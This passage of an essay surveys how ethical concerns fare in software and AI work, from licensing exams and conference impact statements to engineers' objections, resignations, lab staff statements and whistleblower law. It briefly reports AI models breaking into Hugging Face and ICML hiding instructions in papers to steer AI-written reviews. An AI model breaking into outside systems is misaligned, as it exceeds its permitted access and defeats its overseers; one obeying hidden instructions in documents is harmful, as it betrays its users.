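A code of ethics has more force when an engineer's licence depends on following it. In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). At first, candidates could qualify by experience alone or take an exam in another branch of engineering. The society, the Texas licensing board and two bodies representing electrical and computer engineers then developed a software engineering exam, available from 2013.

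Only 81 candidates took the software engineering licensing exam in its first five sittings, and 19 people registered for the sixth. NCEES, the council that runs US engineering exams, requires a review when an exam attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. A committee considered whether the numbers could grow and recommended ending the exam, which NCEES did after April 2019.

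IEEE-USA, one of the bodies behind the exam, blamed part of the shortage on the requirement that candidates first pass a general test of engineering fundamentals. Many competent software engineers had no preparation for that test. Those who can pass it may still take the licensing exam in computer engineering.

The licensing exam drew 81 candidates in a country with more than a million software developers. The law lets nearly all of them work without a licence, so the exam was a burden with little benefit, and an awkward prerequisite does not explain so few candidates. The low turnout suggests that software engineers won't volunteer for a binding rule, but it doesn't show whether such a rule would work if the law required it.

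There are reasonable arguments against requiring software engineers to hold a licence. The ACM opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. Licensing is also better suited to questions about engineers' conduct than about the technology, since a board is unlikely to strike off an engineer for building something lawful.

### The 2020 experiment with impact statements

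Machine learning conferences have more leverage than the ACM, because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, began to require every paper to include an impact statement discussing the work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

It was unclear what would happen to authors who wrote a poor broader impact statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds, while the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement.

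*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and more than 75% believed reviewers had ignored it. Almost 90% said it was unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, and 92% said examples would have helped. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the effects of their research. The survey reached people through mailing lists and social media, so it may have attracted those with strong opinions.

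In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, and in 10% of papers the statement was effectively an opt-out, such as "not applicable".

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
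| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

NeurIPS had told researchers they could leave out the impact statement if their work was very theoretical, so it is mildly encouraging that three-quarters of the theory papers included one anyway. The computer vision statements are less encouraging. They averaged 166 words, even though the field includes facial recognition, while statements in language papers averaged 223, excluding the longest. That one, in the paper that introduced GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis.

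Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements. The most common topic was efficiency, at 30%, which is more often a selling point than an ethical concern. Bias came next at 24%, followed by robustness and reliability at 21% and privacy at 19%. Only 10% discussed the environment and 6% jobs. None of the 11 categories of impact concerned people losing control of AI. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but only 24% indicated who should address the impacts.

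The requirement clearly changed what researchers wrote. Hardly any of the influential earlier papers that Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned a possible negative effect, whereas many of the 2020 statements discussed at least one. The requirement probably changed the research itself much less. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors wrote their statements late in their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was already well advanced.

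### After the statement became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist about responsible research, which included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer no. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for it and other new requirements.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 33% of the 2021 papers, down from about 90% the year before. Most authors in 2020 had evidently written about the effects of their work only because they had to. The comparison is rough, because the researchers searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and could have missed discussions that used different wording. They found none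 in the dozen excluded papers they read.

They then read a random sample of 231 statements, many of which shifted responsibility. About 14% warned about malicious users, and 18% said that using the method outside its intended setting might cause harm. Some authors left the problem to future research or to practitioners, who they said should take "care". Others argued that their paper had only the problems common to its whole subfield. The AI developers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed reasoned similarly.

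Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2% (five papers) described something the researchers had already done about it. One of the five offered a more efficient algorithm to reduce the energy used to train large models. That may well help, but machine learning researchers also pursue efficiency for its own sake.

NeurIPS also had ethics specialists comment on papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. Liu and colleagues analysed 96 of these reviews, covering 50 papers. In two-thirds of them, the reviewer recommended adding material, such as a discussion of misuse or details of how the researchers had treated human subjects. In only 6% did the reviewer recommend removing something. Whenever authors replied, they agreed to at least some of the suggestions. One group promised to stop using an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn over ethical problems, and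 explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

That was a real change to the research, and few impact statements are known to have led to one. But the sample makes the process look better than it is. Nearly all the public reviews are of accepted papers, and NeurIPS did not release the reviews of another 215 papers, which it had rejected. Authors waiting for a decision also have a strong incentive to agree with a reviewer, and the organisers checked whether authors had kept their promises only in the rare cases where acceptance depended on it.

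### The rules in 2026

The two largest machine learning conferences now handle impact statements differently. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but no separate statement. ICML requires a statement but lets authors use a stock sentence to say that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
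|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate statement | Required | Optional | Optional | Required, but stock wording allowed |
| Discussion counts towards page limit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejection on ethical grounds | Conflicting guidance | Possible | Possible in extreme cases | Possible in extreme cases |

The NeurIPS checklist is mainly a reminder. NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that omits it, but reviewers should usually give authors credit for admitting to a problem. This is sensible, because punishing candour would encourage authors to hide problems, but it also lets them comply without changing anything.

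Both conferences also give authors specific duties. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and expects authors who collect data from real people to get their consent or explain why they couldn't. ICML's *Research Ethics*, adapted from the NeurIPS code, requires a reasonable effort to identify risks and encourages authors to propose remedies. In 2025 ICML also told authors who used copyrighted data to address this in the impact statement. A researcher who objects to a colleague's dataset can cite any of these rules, though none of the studies measured how often that happens.

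NeurIPS's rules allow it to withdraw a published paper and report its authors to their universities or employers. But ethics reviewers at both conferences can only advise, and the programme chairs decide whether to reject a paper.

Conferences can enforce a rule vigorously when a breach is easy to prove. Library Learning Space reported that in 2026 ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. These made AI models include telltale phrases in any review they wrote, which the organisers used to catch reviewers who had broken the rules on AI use. Proving that an impact statement was too thin would be much harder.

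### Boilerplate or habit?

Critics argue that the rules for impact statements encourage authors to say as little as possible, because describing a serious danger brings no benefit and may attract an ethics review, while copying a stock sentence does them no harm. One of the researchers in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey predicted that the statements would "become pro forma with time", and ICML has since provided a stock sentence for authors to use. Writing the statements also takes time. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, so at one hour each, the statements would have taken one person more than four years of full-time work.

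Liu and colleagues suggest that writing impact statements could even do harm, because researchers who repeatedly write that the effects of their work are beyond their control may come to believe it more strongly.

Defenders reply that one year with little guidance was not a fair test. Ashurst and colleagues argue that good practice takes time to develop, and that clearer instructions and better incentives could improve the results. There are some signs that expertise is forming. About 16% of the authors in the 2020 survey sought help from outside their team, and the GPT-3 paper had ethics specialists among its authors. It also counts in the rule's favour that a third of papers still discussed their effects on society in 2021, when doing so took up space that could have gone to results. The checklist may have prompted many of these discussions, as it was meant to.

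In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman proposes that researchers discuss harms in the related work section, citing existing criticism of similar technology instead of inventing their own predictions at the last minute. Researchers already know how to do this, and it would lead some of them to read that criticism early enough to act on it. A commenter on her post objected that authors would copy the same few citations from one another, including bad or outdated ones. That seems likely for many papers, though readers could still look up the copied citations.

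The existing studies can't settle the argument, because they mostly examine what authors wrote, and a thoughtful paragraph may change nothing in the research. The same commenter suggested that a conference let a random half of its papers omit the statement, then compare the two halves a year later. Randomising whole research groups would be better, since the same people write many papers and talk to their colleagues. Judges who didn't know which groups had written statements could then check whether, for example, the researchers dropped a disputed dataset, tested for misuse or held back a dangerous model. If the two sets of groups behaved alike after several years, the case that writing statements builds habits would be very weak.

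Such an experiment could also test timing by asking some groups for a statement before they begin. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford reported on a scheme that required researchers to discuss the risks of their proposal with an ethics panel before receiving a grant. After the first year, which covered 41 proposals, 58% of the researchers who responded said the scheme had influenced the design of their project. This is more promising than any of the evidence on conference statements, but it relies on the researchers' own accounts and lacks a comparison group.

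## Taking a concern on: objection, refusal and public warning

A code of ethics can support an engineer who objects, but someone still has to object. Practitioners who take on a concern can raise an objection, refuse to do the work, or warn the public. These options differ in what the practitioner stands to lose and whom they can influence.

| Act | Usual cost | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
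| Objecting inside the organisation | Goodwill, sometimes a promotion | A bug, a feature, or a plan that managers haven't settled |
| Refusing a task | A risk of dismissal | Who does the work, and whether anyone does it |
| Resigning | Salary, unvested shares, any further say in the project | Little, unless the person is hard to replace or attracts public attention |
| Reporting to an authority | Often a career, and years of waiting | Anything the authority has the power to order |
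| Acting collectively | Less for each person, more for the organisers | A contract or policy, while the pressure lasts |

### What software engineers tried

In the summer of 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work (*It's about power*, 2023). They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

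Whether an objection succeeded depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. After a series of crane accidents, one engineer reported an error in his company's crane simulations. The company investigated and found a data entry mistake. On another job, the same engineer objected to a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have denied some owners insurance. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An interviewee at a payday lender thought the whole business was wrong but never raised the concern with the founders, seeing no point in it.

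Some engineers had more success when they raised practical objections instead of ethical ones. A machine learning researcher was uneasy about a project to identify people from their faces. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, arguing that the team was too small for the harder task. But this argument gave the managers no reason to avoid face identification once they had more staff.

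Open refusal worked at least once. A developer of hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives by rushing out an update. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Others refused secretly. One engineer, whose employer wanted a way around spam filters, deliberately built one that worked badly. That protected him, but it also let the employer conclude that the job needed a better programmer.

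Resignations had mixed results. One company hired a replacement, while one project probably died because the person who left was its only competent developer. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that some of his favourite employees left over its work for US immigration enforcement, but the contract continued.

Money and visas kept many people from acting on their concerns. Workers on a US H-1B visa who lose their job must find a new one quickly or leave the country. One interviewee could afford to act because he had just received life insurance money after his father's death. Raising a concern was also frightening. The engineer who had objected to the insurance feature was once so distressed by an assignment that he vomited in the car park before work. Hardly anyone mentioned unions, and the one interviewee who had tried to organise colleagues did so alone.

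Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training and checklists teach engineers to spot problems but don't give them the power they need to fix them. The interviews support this well. But the study recruited people who had ethical concerns to report, and engineers whose managers fixed a problem quickly may not have thought it worth reporting.

### How often speaking up works

A broader survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), had more hopeful results. It recruited 217 software practitioners through a website that pays research participants. Of these, 123 saw ethical issues in their employer's software, and most of them answered further questions.

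| Among those who saw ethical issues | Rarely or never |
|---|---|
| Gave their views to senior colleagues | 19% |
| Had the ability to intervene | 25% |
| Saw their views influence the final product | 27% |

Most of these practitioners thus had at least occasional influence. Their concerns included problems like poor access for disabled users, which a company can often fix without changing its business. Still, 38% of those who answered said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical.

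Women were more likely than men to take their views to senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that their views had changed the product. Olson and colleagues suggest that marginalised practitioners are more alert to ethical issues and better able to act on them. They can't establish this from their sample, because 29% were white men from the Global North and 28% were Black women from the Global South. The differences could come from race, sex, country or employer. Women and Black respondents also reported more discussion of ethics when they joined their companies, so they may have worked at companies more willing to listen.

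Fear of reprisal has some basis. Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out* reports on a survey of 280 software engineers, 53% of whom had suspected malpractice at work. Of the 116 who reported wrongdoing to their employer, 75% said they had faced retaliation. The survey counted everything from dismissal to "being treated differently" as retaliation, and a person who misses a promotion can't always know whether that was the reason. But even if half of those who said they had faced retaliation were mistaken, more than a third of those who spoke up would have suffered for it. Fear may also silence fewer people than one might expect. About 148 respondents had suspected malpractice, so if the 116 all came from that group, more than three-quarters of it spoke up.

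### An expert resigns: Parnas and missile defence

David Parnas was better placed to object than most of these engineers. His research in the 1970s had helped establish how to divide software into modules, and he had a university post. In 1985 he joined a panel that paid $1,000 a day to advise the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas had worked for the US Navy for years and did not object to military research. He resigned that June because he believed nobody could build software for the shield that people would have reason to trust.

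David Parnas argued in eight short essays that the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative could not be trusted. The designers could not know in advance what missiles and decoys the Soviet Union would use, so they could not fully specify what the software had to do. They could not test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and a battle would be over too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. Ordinary software becomes reliable only because people use it, find its faults and repair them, which would not be possible here.

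Testing parts of the system could not make up for this, because a program that works with two inputs may fail with one in between. In other fields, engineers can rely on inferring the results between tests. For example, a bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15. If a program's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, testing every combination at a million a second would take about 13 days. With 60 conditions, it would take more than 36,000 years.

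The rest of the panel disagreed. In a report that December, it argued that the software was feasible if designers divided the work among many loosely connected stations, so that one could fail without disabling the others. It criticised the military for treating software as an afterthought in its existing designs. Parnas replied that the stations would still have to share information, and that nobody could be sure they would fail independently. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely agreed with him. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

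The programme continued after Parnas resigned, and the government had spent about $30 billion on it by 1993, when it dropped the original goal. The end of the Cold War probably had more to do with that decision than software did. But Parnas changed the debate. The panel had to answer him in public, and any expert could check his reasoning without access to secrets. Thousands of university scientists also pledged not to accept money from the programme. Both they and Parnas gave up less than an engineer who loses a salary.

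### Objecting and then complying: Volkswagen

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and accepted a statement of facts that describes how its emissions fraud began. In 2006 its engineers could not design a diesel engine that met new American limits on nitrogen oxides and would still appeal to buyers, so they wrote software that reduced emissions only when it detected that a car was on a test stand. That autumn some engineers objected and took the matter to a senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

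The engineers complied, and so did others for years afterwards. When parts of the exhaust system began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road. They changed the software to recognise tests better, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars as they were driven. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told California officials about the software, against his supervisors' instructions, and the company confessed two weeks later. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the fraud has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. James Liang, an engineer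 who helped develop the software, was sentenced to 40 months in prison.

The managers who heard the objections in 2006 already knew what the software was for, so the objections gave them no new information. Only someone outside that chain of command could have stopped its use. An engineer who had gone to the regulator that year would probably have lost his job, but he might have saved the company from a far larger loss. Complying did not turn out to be safe for Liang either.

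### Google and Project Maven

Employees are harder to ignore when thousands object at once. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The news spread inside the company early in 2018, and that April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying Google should not be in "the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, though it continued other military work.

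This is one of the clearest cases of employees changing what a company builds. Conditions favoured the employees because Google was competing hard for machine learning researchers. Its managers had also told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails suggested they hoped for much more. The employees' demand was specific, and Google could meet it in a day.

But the change applied only to Google. The military continued Maven with other contractors, and Palantir became the most important of them. Google's restraint did not last. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments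 to protect people and support national security. This is a serious argument, since a democracy's armed forces will get AI from some supplier and a more careful one might be better, but it applied equally in 2018, when Google decided the other way.

In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. The Information reported that month that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The employees used much the same tactic as in 2018, but military work had become a bigger business, and years of layoffs had probably weakened their position.

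### A statement that management signed

Three months later, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that their bosses also supported. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. An early version listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems. Because each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

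Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. It also sets no threshold at which slowing should begin and commits the signatories to nothing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", though they were concerned about the direction of the technology.

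Unlike the Maven letter, a statement that management supports carries little risk for employees who sign it. Signing alongside the chief executive shows that an employee shares the concern, but not what she would give up for it or whether she would have signed if the chief executive had opposed the statement. Most signatories had therefore not yet taken the concern on, in the sense of making a sacrifice. Signing was closer to shifting responsibility, because it left the next step to the government.

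That shift makes sense because a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful rival, and no company can verify what its competitors are doing. Governments can require inspections and negotiate with other governments. But the labs also have knowledge and power. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

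Management's support also gives the statement an advantage over protest, because the people who decide what the labs train and release are among those who signed it. Google's employees had to change their chief executive's mind, whereas Amodei had already signed. If a workable agreement to slow down is ever proposed, the statement will make it harder for these companies to deny that the problem is real. Its value depends on what the leaders do when slowing down would be against their interests.

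### A resignation and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

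Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He cited this as proof that he was not exaggerating the company's technology to raise its value. This is good evidence of his sincerity, but it is incomplete because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, Coxon had no hidden wrongdoing to expose. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, summarises his complaint that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

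Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. He and Coxon disagreed about what to do. A researcher who stays can work on the missing plan, but also helps a company that is building the dangerous systems. Leaving ends that help, but the company can hire a replacement who worries less.

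Coxon's resignation mainly affected people outside the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the insiders' fears and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Fortune (2026) counted at least four prominent protests over safety that staff at these labs had already made since 2023, either by leaving or by signing a joint statement.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI withdrew them and let former staff keep their shares. This reduced the financial risk of speaking out for later employees, but it didn't change how OpenAI built its models. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AI.

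The same phrase came up again in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang had helped run OpenAI's safety case programme and had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement used. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

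| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports or suspects | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the break-in | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and talking to it was his job |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting; she had asked for its removal and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |
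| Balesni | He put safety above the company's near-term interests | He shared material with outsiders as part of his work, after removing sensitive details and consulting his managers |

OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

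The public evidence does not show who is right, and each side may be partly right. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation. Someone in Korbak's position could have broken a rule about confidential information while doing what an outside audit needs. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details, but without them other employees can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals, and that can discourage them from speaking up even if the company acted fairly.

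Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors employee-like access, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The request for clear rules should be the easiest to grant, because the rules would help the company too. If OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct, clearer rules might have prevented the breaches.

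### What the law protects

Legal protection makes the most difference when an employee reports to someone with power over the employer. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told American and South Korean regulators that the company was mishandling engine defects. Hyundai fired him and accused him of leaking trade secrets. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia later accepted penalties for recalling 1.6 million vehicles too slowly. In 2021 the US road safety regulator paid Kim more than $24 million under a law that lets it give informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. His report worked because the law required carmakers to recall defective cars, documents proved the delay, and a regulator had the power to act on them.

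AI workers have had much weaker protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law to protect staff who report catastrophic risks from frontier models. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law expressly includes risks from a model that evades its developer's control. A frontier developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of this kind, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

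That rule on proof would help in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the employer cites misconduct and the employee suspects another motive. But the act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a danger may not qualify. The report must also go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, which excludes reports made only to METR or a journalist.

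The requirement of a specific danger excludes many of the concerns that practitioners raise. Coxon feared what competition would lead his employer to do, and Google's employees objected to a lawful contract. Neither could have identified a breach of the act or a particular impending incident. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect reports of dangers from AI more broadly, but it too would leave disputes over a lawful contract to the employees and their managers.

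## Why some concerns changed what was built and others did not

An employee who reports a danger still needs someone with authority to act on it. Car makers redesigned their steering columns and Microsoft banned unsafe copying commands, but Ford sold the Pinto for years with a fuel tank it knew how to protect. There are at least six rival explanations for such differences, and each could be false.

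| Explanation | Builders act on a concern when... | Evidence against it would be... |
|---|---|---|
| Training and culture | their education taught them to care about the public | the same engineers taking up one concern and neglecting another |
| Incentives inside firms | ignoring it would hurt their company or career | costly changes that bring the company no benefit |
| Law and liability | a court or regulator could punish them | change without legal pressure, or companies that break the law anyway |
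| Visible harm | outsiders can see the harm and trace it to the product | repairs made before anyone is hurt |
| Measurability | someone has turned it into a number | neglect of a harm that engineers have already measured |
| Cost to the product | the remedy leaves the product much as it was | neglect of a cheap remedy |

### What engineering students learn to care about

In *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech reports on 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at MIT, Smith College, Olin College and the University of Massachusetts. She asked how important it was to them to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help people in need. All four goals mattered less to them in their fourth year than in their first. By their third year, they also rated understanding the consequences of technology as less important to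 a successful career, with the average falling from 4.39 to 3.94 out of 5.

Cech's better-known article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), covers 326 students. Their average score for the four goals fell from 2.94 to 2.74, a drop of about a quarter of the typical spread between students. According to UNC Charlotte's summary of the article, concern did not recover among students who went on to engineering jobs.

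Cech blames the programmes for the decline in students' concern, because students who thought their programme emphasised ethics, policy and a broad education kept more of it. The 2010 paper calls this relationship causal, which is too strong. Students who care about ethics may simply notice it more in their courses, and the statistical model explained less than 6% of the variation in how students' concern changed. Cech also had no comparison group from other subjects, so the decline could be common among people between 18 and 22. Over half of the larger sample attended MIT.

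A later study did not find the decline. In *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) asked students at four other US universities nearly the same four questions between 2015 and 2019. The average among 278 students was 2.97 in the first year and 2.95 in the last. By their final year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more disagreed that risky uses of new technology are entirely the user's responsibility.

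This study has weaknesses too. Of the 757 students who answered the first survey, fewer than 40% answered the last, and the 2016 election may have kept social questions on their minds. The scores may not be directly comparable, since Cech describes her scale as having four points in one place and five in another. Together, the two studies suggest that engineering education sometimes, but not always, coincides with a modest loss of concern.

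*Disengaging or Disappearing* raises another possibility, that the most socially motivated students leave engineering. Their leaving can't explain Cech's result, because she analysed only students who stayed, but it could still affect who ends up in the profession.

Even a real decline would not explain much about which concerns changed what was built. When a 1966 law made crash protection compulsory, General Motors did not replace its engineers, and people with the same training began to build different cars. Training may still affect which engineers notice a problem.

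### Who takes the risk inside a company

In the late 2010s, technology companies began hiring people to handle ethics. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call them "ethics owners", because in corporate language a person who "owns" a project is responsible for it, often across several divisions. They interviewed such staff and found that the work conflicted with three older commitments in the industry, which were meritocracy (roughly, the belief that talented engineers can be trusted to work things out), technological solutionism (that problems have technical solutions) and market fundamentalism (that a company can do only what the market rewards). They warned that ethics could be absorbed into these commitments instead of changing them.

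For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees' colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money and resisted anything that might delay a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive.

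Performance targets made it harder for ethical concerns to change what was built. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and the intern had three bosses in three months.

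Without formal authority, ethics staff had to rely on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Another, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he had to blow the whistle. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who also often felt a stronger duty to speak up.

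These interviews show how the pressure works but not how common it is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and those with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk.

Ethics jobs were also insecure. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google cut their responsible-AI teams during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team and said that its product teams now had people accountable for applying its principles, according to Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023). This defence is reasonable, since ethics staff themselves complain about being consulted too late, but a reviewer inside a product team reports to the manager who wants to launch the product.

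A former member of Microsoft's security programme suggests in *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that scalability is another reason. He recalls a colleague telling him that Microsoft didn't require code reviews because they "don't scale". An ethics specialist can advise only a few teams at a time, whereas automated checks can scale.

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a disbanded team's work to see whether product teams kept it up. The best recent evidence is a broader review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which covers 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. Before about 2022, employees who tested models for bias usually did so on their own initiative. Later studies describe regular procedures, specialised jobs and, at some companies, documentation that counts towards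 an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and researchers still describe responsible AI teams as badly understaffed.

The review covers few studies of generative AI and only two controlled experiments, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft. But newer accounts are consistent with its findings. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", and one said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery". Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent employees left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. One of them, safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most".

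The review also offers some of the best evidence that law influences practitioners. Four surveys compared how important practitioners considered different concerns, and privacy, the most strongly regulated, came first in all of them. Practitioners told researchers that citing a present or future law was an effective way to get funding from their managers. But Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. Scholars have documented this in American companies' responses to discrimination and privacy law.

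### The year-2000 fault

The repair of the year-2000 fault, often called Y2K, shows that builders sometimes act before harm is visible. Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits. They expected companies to replace the programs long before 2000. Many companies didn't, and unless repaired, their programs would read "00" as 1900 in 2000. A pension program that subtracted a birth year of 65 from a current year of 00 would get an age of −65.

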